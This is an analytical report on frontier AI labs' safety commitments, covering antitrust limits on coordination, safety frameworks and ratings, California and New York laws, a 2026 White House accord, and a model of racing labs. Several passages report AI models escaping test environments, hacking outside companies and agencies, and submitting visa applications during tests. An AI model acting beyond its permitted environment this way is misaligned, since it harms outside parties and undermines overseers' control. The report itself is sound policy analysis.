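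In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead was still calling for new ones in November 2025. The old guidelines would have given frontier labs little reassurance anyway, because their "safety zones" covered only groups with no more than 20% of a market, or research with at least three independent rivals. Labs can ask the Justice Department for an opinion on a particular plan, but that doesn't stop private lawsuits. The White House accord doesn't stop them either, since a voluntary statement can't create an exemption from the Sherman Act.

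The government could organize a joint pause. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defense when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. FEMA used it during the 2020 pandemic to let suppliers of masks and other medical goods coordinate. An administration would have to find that an AI agreement was necessary for national defense, and the companies couldn't start it without the government.

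The European Commission's 2023 guidelines describe sustainability standards that are unlikely to raise competition concerns. Any company can join, outsiders don't have to comply, and members may go further than the standard requires. The Commission wrote the guidelines for environmental and social goals, so labs that relied on them for AI safety would be trying something new.

### Do safety coalitions protect incumbents?

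In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture," meaning that it was stirring up fear to get rules that would hurt smaller companies. Many developers of open-weight models make the same complaint about the big labs.

Safety standards can favor the large labs that propose them. If a standard requires $20 million of testing a year, it costs a lab with $10 billion in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, but it costs a start-up with $50 million in revenue 40%. Labs also tend to propose rules they already meet. For example, a company that publishes its model's weights can't comply with a standard that requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. That rule may be reasonable, but it also removes the closed labs' cheapest competitors.

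This can happen without incumbents intending it. In Bangladesh, the smallest factories had the most trouble paying for repairs, although the brands did not want to drive them out of business.

The complaint fits some holdouts much better than others. Meta is far bigger than Anthropic, so the cost of testing can't explain why it hasn't signed the EU code. Companies that dislike a standard can also use antitrust law to attack it. The case against the soy traders began with politicians allied with farmers who wanted to sell the excluded soy, and it ended without a finding that the traders had harmed anyone.

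A coalition could avoid some of the harm to entrants by giving outsiders votes on the standard and publishing its tests for anyone to run. It could also reserve its heaviest duties for large companies, as California's Senate Bill 53 does for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold has a drawback that free tests don't, because a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially by starting from weights that someone else has released.

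## How far have AI safety commitments spread, and are they kept?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and about eighteen months later twelve companies had one, though no law required it. Frameworks spread much faster than saw brakes, but they are much easier to adopt. A few people can write one in several weeks, and until recently nobody could penalize a company for ignoring its own.

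### Who followed Anthropic, and when

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts models into safety levels, somewhat like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic must put stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened.

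The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks between February 3 and February 10, the day the Paris summit opened.

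| Step by Meta or xAI | Date | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| Both promise a framework in Seoul | May 2024 | Three rivals had published one |
| Meta publishes its framework | February 3, 2025 | The Seoul deadline was a week away |
| xAI publishes a draft | February 10, 2025 | The deadline had arrived |
| xAI signs the EU code's safety chapter | July 31, 2025 | The AI Act's duties were two days away |
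| xAI publishes a final framework | August 20, 2025 | Those duties had begun |
| xAI agrees to government tests before release | May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to such tests in 2024 |
| Both publish fuller frameworks | By June 2026 | California's law had taken effect, and EU fines were coming |

Rivals' example alone did little to persuade Meta, which had more than sixteen months to copy Anthropic but published its framework only a week before the Seoul deadline. The prospect of a law is a less likely reason, since California's governor had vetoed a strict safety bill in September 2024 and the EU code was still a draft. But the early frameworks helped indirectly. The Seoul commitments were much the same as those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, so governments could point to three competitors that were already meeting them.

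xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models, and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date and published in August, less than three weeks after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The law is not the only possible reason. In July xAI's chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Nor was xAI's founder against regulation as such. Musk had supported the vetoed California bill, which Meta and OpenAI opposed.

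The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the tests in the table. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with it, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements also allow the center to assess models after release. xAI adopted a practice that two rivals had started, but it did so at the government's request.

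Safety frameworks spread much further than the strongest promises in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so the median company had achieved about a third of what its competitors had shown to be feasible.

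Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, and few specify who has the final say. Some companies weakened their frameworks in later versions without giving a clear reason. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, so a company could do better or worse in practice than its score suggests.

### What the 2023 White House promises show about membership

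In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13% and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

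A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, for example by guarding its weights well without disclosing how. The White House had created no mechanism to check, so neither the public nor the other signers could tell whether a company had broken a promise or kept it privately.

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. The overall average implies that the other ten averaged at most about 47%. This gap doesn't prove that belonging to the Forum makes a company keep its promises.

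The Forum may attract companies that would have done well anyway. Its entry requirements favor firms that already do safety work. All six also made the White House commitments in the first round, so they had more time to act on them. They build large models, while some of the other ten, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly sell software and services. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the commitments don't suit every company that made them.

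The scoring also slightly favors members of the Frontier Model Forum. Two of the 30 indicators concern a forum or other mechanism for sharing information, and joining the Forum is an obvious way to satisfy them.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, almost a year after the other four founded it. Scoring those two before and after they joined would be a better test, but the study scored each company only once. Responsible Care had a similar selection problem in the opposite direction, because it attracted the dirtier chemical companies.

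### Has refusing the EU code cost Meta anything?

The EU code gives a cleaner comparison, because the same law binds companies that sign it and companies that refuse, in the same market. A company that signs the safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its riskiest models, and must report serious incidents within days. In return, the Commission checks its compliance with the law mainly against the code.

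Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does not sign can expect more requests for information. The Commission may count a signature in a company's favor when it sets a fine.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so a fine of 3% would be roughly $6 billion. A signer that broke the Act would face the same maximum, so the fine is a weaker reason to sign than its size suggests. Meta can also keep a product out of Europe, as it did with some versions of its Llama models that process images.

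In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta had refused to sign the code because it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. The Act's text gives some support to this kind of complaint, because the Act is general and the code is detailed. But Google and OpenAI signed the code under the same Act.

xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The safety chapter was probably also the easiest one for xAI to accept. It had already published a draft framework, whereas the copyright chapter concerns the material that a company uses to train its models.

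It is too early to tell whether signers get gentler treatment than Meta. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, since August, and its investigations are slow. It took two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to fine Musk's social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

Both signers and non-signers of the code had accidents in this period. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all signed, admitted that their models had hacked other companies and government agencies during tests that should have been contained, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Meta disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment, as Mascellino notes. Signing didn't prevent such failures. But a count of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of safety, because a company that looks for problems and reports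 them will seem worse than one that doesn't.

### A signer in last place

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent comparison of companies' conduct. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades.

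| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | EU code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | No | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | D- (0.88) | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Safety chapter only | Yes |
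| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral AI | F (0.33) | F | Yes | Yes |

The four companies that signed the whole EU code score 1.82 on average, and the other five score 0.84. The whole difference comes from three of the signers, which already led on safety before the code existed. Mistral, the other signer, signed everything in the table but finished last. Meta finished fourth despite refusing to sign the code.

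**Meta** rose from sixth place in the previous edition. Its grade improved only from D to D+, but that was enough to pass companies that had also received a D. The institute credits it with a more detailed framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophic harm. The panel still criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars people from speaking ill of the company, and for discouraging dissent in other ways.

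**xAI** fell from fourth to seventh. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the risk thresholds in xAI's framework to decisions about releasing a model. The framework got only a slightly better grade than Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not published one. xAI may have fallen partly because it didn't answer the institute's survey this time.

**Mistral** is harder to interpret. A week before it signed the EU code, its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. The institute says Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, and it urges the company to publish a full safety framework. Mistral promised in Seoul to do so by February 2025. The EU code lets companies give their frameworks to regulators without publishing them in full, so Mistral could be keeping the code while breaking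 the Seoul promise.

The Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, is also an advocacy group. In 2023 it organized an open letter asking labs to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. In October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be developed safely. The 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. The panel includes the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

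The experts could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and they had to rely mainly on company disclosures. The institute concedes that it can't always distinguish a secretive company from a careless one, or check whether what companies say about themselves is true. So the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba means nothing, and the gap between Meta and xAI calls for some caution. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too large for these limitations to explain. Meta placed fourth without signing the EU code, which counts as an indicator, while Mistral placed last despite having signed it.

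The leaders have also lowered their standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C. A holdout that catches up with the leaders may therefore be meeting a lower standard than they once set.

### What Chinese developers have promised

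Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed the EU code or the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 they and fifteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. The signatories agreed to maintain safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and tell the public more about how they manage risks.

The Chinese commitments covered many of the same topics as the Seoul commitments, so Western pledges may have influenced the text. But the Chinese commitments were less demanding, because they did not ask companies to define intolerable risks and stop if they couldn't control them.

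Chinese developers also work under binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to go through a security assessment and register their models with the authorities before offering a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public. Much of this process concerns illegal content and political control, but the regulator can keep a service off the market, which no Western coalition can do.

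The Future of Life Institute attributes the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to these rules rather than to the companies' own efforts. It reports that none of the three has published a safety framework. Z.ai answered the survey, and the institute considers it more open than its Chinese peers, but the framework Z.ai owed under the Seoul commitments was sixteen months late when the institute stopped collecting evidence. One criticism of the Chinese companies is that they show "complete passivity" by leaving extreme risks entirely to the government. A Chinese executive might reply that the state would decide such questions anyway.

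### How two states turned promises into duties

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The largest of them must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days. The law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

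Most of this was familiar to the early adopters. Anthropic had been publishing a framework for two years and endorsed the bill before it passed. The law added fairly little work for Anthropic and made its competitors adopt similar practices, so the endorsement fits the six-lab example's prediction of how a complying company will behave.

Companies that had been slower now risk a penalty if they don't keep their promises. If xAI violates its own framework, California can now seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as one. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for Meta, so bad publicity and the attention of a state attorney general may be the bigger threat.

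The law holds each company to whatever framework it wrote. A promise to stop development at a precise threshold is much easier to break than a promise to "consider" appropriate measures, so the fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A minimum standard for what frameworks must contain would reduce that incentive, and the EU code comes closer to having one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law in most respects but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The Future of Life Institute also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among state rules in force or on the way.

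Anthropic's voluntary practice became a legal duty in California in a little over two years, while automatic braking may take fifteen years to get from pledge to rule. The labs' frameworks gave lawmakers a ready-made requirement that several companies were already meeting, which made it hard for opponents to call it impossible.

The state laws still don't cover developers that train capable models with less computing power. The laws also may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

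### The White House accord and its first deadlines

The US government responded to the hacking incidents with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On September 21, 2026, more than twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, but the United States did not join them. Eight days later, Trump signed the accord with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

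The document is less than 400 words long and has no penalties. At first it had no dates either, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on a timetable on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out that timetable.

| Layer | What the company promised in September | Timetable agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
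| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an outsider assess the controls | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to grade "each other's homework." Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked in an AFP interview who would punish a company that broke its word, but said companies can't simply ignore a public promise of this kind.

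The "self-police" accord covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) does not call for anyone to slow down. The article reports that Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs will reduce the danger.

The signers already followed several of the accord's measures, but the outside audit could change what some of them do. In July the Future of Life Institute had told Meta to set up audits of its safety framework and Google DeepMind to submit to an independent audit. Meta and Nvidia have stayed out of the EU code, so the accord's audit measure reaches two companies that the code does not. If Meta has an auditor in January that it lacked in July, the accord will deserve at least part of the credit.

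The value of an audit depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to see and whom it tells. The companies choose their own auditors, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also sets its own minimum standards for its controls, so an auditor can confirm that a company meets a weak standard. The chemical industry's auditors did this when they checked for management systems but not emissions.

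The government has done more since September than the accord's text required. On October 4, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The task force told labs to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

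That language is stronger than the accord's, but the accord gives the task force no power to punish a signer. The trade commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. That power would be much harder to use against a company that hired an auditor but gave it little to examine.

On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The 120 days end around February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. By then the task force should know which of the six companies have an auditor and a working board committee,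 but it will probably know very little about what the auditors found. Amazon and Microsoft have no deadlines because they did not sign.

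## Can AI labs promise restraint on condition that rivals join?

The White House accord's auditors will look at each company's safeguards, but the accord does not limit how fast a company develops its next model. A coalition could try to strengthen safeguards or slow development. A lab can strengthen its safeguards by blocking requests for help with weapons or better protecting its model weights, while still releasing models as often as before. It slows development by training its next model later, holding back a finished one, or giving less of its computing power to research.

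Slowing down costs a lab much more if its rivals don't slow down too. Suppose a lab sells $2 billion of AI services a month and spends $50 million a month on safeguards. The safeguards cost the same whatever its rivals do. Now suppose the lab also delays a new model by three months. If its rivals wait too, customers have nothing better to switch to. If they don't wait and they take a quarter of the lab's sales, the lab loses $1.5 billion over the three months. The rivals can also use their newer models to speed up their own research, which may be worth more to them than the sales.

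In practice the two overlap, because testing takes time. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that OpenAI cut its testing time before releases in response to competition.

### How the labs word their conditions

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's older safety framework committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. That commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but it says of the more ambitious recommendations that "we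 cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

An appendix adds three promises that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases is in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

| Lab | Condition | What the lab promises or allows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
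| Anthropic | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI | It can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It "could adjust" its own safeguards in that area |

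Anthropic's conditions lead it to do more when its rivals are careful or far behind, while OpenAI's condition lets it do less when a rival is careless. Before doing less, OpenAI has to judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it has to announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

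Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was less specific, saying that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month put the condition in its definition of the "critical" threshold, which a model reached only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A model that added nothing to what a rival had already released might therefore not count. Both companies have since updated their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" as all four labs weakened their pledges to pause.

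Anthropic's first two promises don't require it to delay anything if it is level with a single careless competitor. One requires it to wait for a strong safety argument if it is well ahead, and the other requires it to be as careful as its competitors if everyone near the frontier is careful. The policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

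That gap became important in November 2026, when Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. It bases the term "highly capable" on this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based that statement on what it expects from future models and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. The first promise would also require clear evidence that no competitor will meet the threshold soon. Such evidence is hard to imagine when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart."

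Anthropic slowed down somewhat anyway. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models. So a lab can slow down without its rivals, at least for several weeks. Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic slowed down, because they don't know when training would otherwise have started.

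### Is every lab waiting for another?

Anthropic says it made the rewrite because the total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful lab pauses while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful lab loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

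Critics reply that if every lab makes its restraint depend on the others, no lab has to go first. Under Anthropic's second promise, for example, if two labs adopted it and neither could yet make a convincing safety argument, neither would have to delay and both would still be keeping their word. A third lab that never adopted the promise could also release them both from it by being careless. Critics also point out that the old policy bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did, so adding the condition took away most of its force.

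The old promise might not have survived a real test, though. Anthropic dropped it before it ever required a long pause, and a promise that a company will abandon when it becomes expensive doesn't protect anyone. A conditional promise can work, as it did for the office-cleaning contractors who agreed to raise wages once enough competitors had signed. But a union counted those signatures and announced when they reached the threshold. Anthropic has to judge its competitors' safety "as far as we can tell," often without enough information, and a company under commercial pressure may find the evidence unconvincing.

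### The calls for a coordinated pause

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also said he would support a pause.

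The Future of Life Institute found that all these calls depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to stop first. They also had not settled what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

In July OpenAI paused its own training for a different reason. Its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked two outside companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios. The June proposals had not led to a pause, and this one applied only to OpenAI.

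A week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. It soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't bind their employers.

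*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only that the US government back international work on technical tools and forms of oversight that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to use them yet. The signers say every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together.

Such a modest request attracted people who disagree about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments:

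- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.
- John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

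By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The number of signatures can't show how many signers would accept a slowdown at their own company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek similar terms with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. The second needed rivals to join and, for some forms of coordination, legal help from the government.

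### A model of three racing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much more a common limit could achieve than one lab acting alone. Three identical labs each decide what share of their computing power to use for research into more capable AI. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

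More capable models are more dangerous, but safety research accumulates over time. A lab that moves slowly therefore knows more about how to control its models when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer exposed to the risks of each level, but in Gan's main case the benefit of knowing more is larger.

The labs compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

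The three labs also share the danger, since a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stood to gain. When deciding how fast to go, each lab considers the extra risk to itself but ignores the extra risk to the other two.

Gan combines these two forces in a "hurdle," the reduction in risk that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For a racing lab, the hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start helps and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule slows all three labs equally, no lab loses its place in the contest and the rule reflects the whole risk. The hurdle is then only *r*, or 0.25%, so a racing lab requires 33 times as much risk reduction for each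 month of delay as the labs would under a shared rule.

| Case | Computing power used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One of three labs nearly stops | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
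| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs have to cut research to almost nothing to reach 69 months, because their computing power doubles every six months. Halving the research share delays the end of the period by only about four months.

When one lab nearly stops, the other two slow down a little, probably because they have one fewer serious competitor. This reduces the risk by just over a quarter as much as the same rule would if it bound all three labs. A common rule that delays the labs by no more than a year reduces the risk more than one lab's near-total stop. But the rule has to be binding, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

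In this model the White House accord doesn't slow the race, because a lab that passes its audit gains as much from going faster as it did before. But if every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the lower risk by raising their research share to 75%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

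The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then sets *κ*, the strength of the contest, to the value that makes them choose this. The model therefore can't confirm that a contest causes the race. The 69 months and the effect of one lab's restraint are results, but they depend on those inputs.

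If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so there is much less to gain. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, which should be riskier. The model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers during the race. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it, so it can't promise to slow down if others do, or speed up when it catches a rival cheating. The model therefore can't test a trigger clause.

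Gan summarizes two other models from 2026 that differ on these points. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose how fast to advance while the level considered safe rises over time. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, whereas Gan's labs race even at a 75% chance of losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh also find that slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount of resources among more firms and find that a larger share goes into speed. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power and finds that adding labs gives each one a stronger reason to race. However, if every new lab also adds its own danger, labs may spend less on research.

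### How much time a lead buys

An outsider's open-weight release can undo a coalition's restraint, so the coalition's lead over open-weight developers limits how long it can usefully wait. If the lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it, and a five-month delay leaves the outsiders ahead for the last two months. Customers who want the best model can then switch to one with fewer safeguards.

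A delay may set a lab back somewhat less than this. Open-weight developers learn from closed models' published methods and answers, so they have less to copy when closed labs release less. A lab that delays a release but keeps training also keeps its technical lead, though it loses sales. When a model is good at finding security flaws, even a few weeks' delay can help, because software companies can fix the flaws before everyone has such a tool. A few weeks would help much less with a danger that takes years of research to solve.

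Axios reports that open-weight models are catching up and that American labs and officials fear losing their lead to China. This gives leading labs a reason to refuse any long pause that excludes Chinese developers. Amodei proposes keeping export controls on advanced chips while seeking terms with China, so that the lead lasts long enough to use some of it for safety work.

The labs don't agree on how to treat open-weight developers. Days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, nearly every major technology company signed a letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Nvidia and Microsoft led it, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. In Gan's model, labs would even slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. But actual releases are late and incomplete,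 and foreign rivals, which the model omits, could also use them.

### An interim agreement for frontier labs

The actors' union signed agreements on its proposed terms with willing film producers while the studios held out. A version for AI would have to treat safeguards and speed differently, because a lab can adopt safeguards on its own much more easily than it can slow down.

The terms on safeguards would apply from the day a lab signs. They could include outside evaluators with the same access as employees, prompt reports of serious incidents and protection of model weights. The terms on speed would depend on rivals joining. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a good starting point because an evaluator can check it from two dates, the day a model finishes training and the day researchers first use it to develop the next one. Once enough labs had signed, the wait might rise to 60 days. To check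 a limit on the share of computing power used for research, as in Gan's model, someone would have to decide what counts as research.

The trigger clause should count shares of computing power, as the Montreal Protocol counted shares of consumption. Suppose five labs have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the computing power at the frontier. If the longer wait starts once labs with 75% have signed, only the largest lab can block it on its own, but if the threshold is 95%, any of the five can. The lower threshold makes it harder for a single holdout to block the wait, but it may leave a quarter of the computing power outside the agreement. Someone other than the labs should decide when the threshold has been reached, to avoid the weakness in Anthropic's current promises.

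Verification has to be fast. By Gan's numbers, cheating undetected for a month raises a lab's odds against a rival by 8%, and doing so for six months raises them by 57%. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators could read training logs and talk to staff, while cloud companies could confirm how much computing power a lab had rented. Labs with their own data centers would need meters or inspections instead.

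An **expiry date** would make signing less risky. The agreement could last a year, or until a law imposed similar duties on every frontier lab, if that came sooner. If an outsider caught up, members could drop the longer wait after 30 days' notice but would have to keep their safeguards. This exit could follow OpenAI's conditions, which require a public announcement and protections better than the rival's. A clause like California's, which let early signers renegotiate if a later signer got better terms, would also discourage labs from waiting for easier terms.

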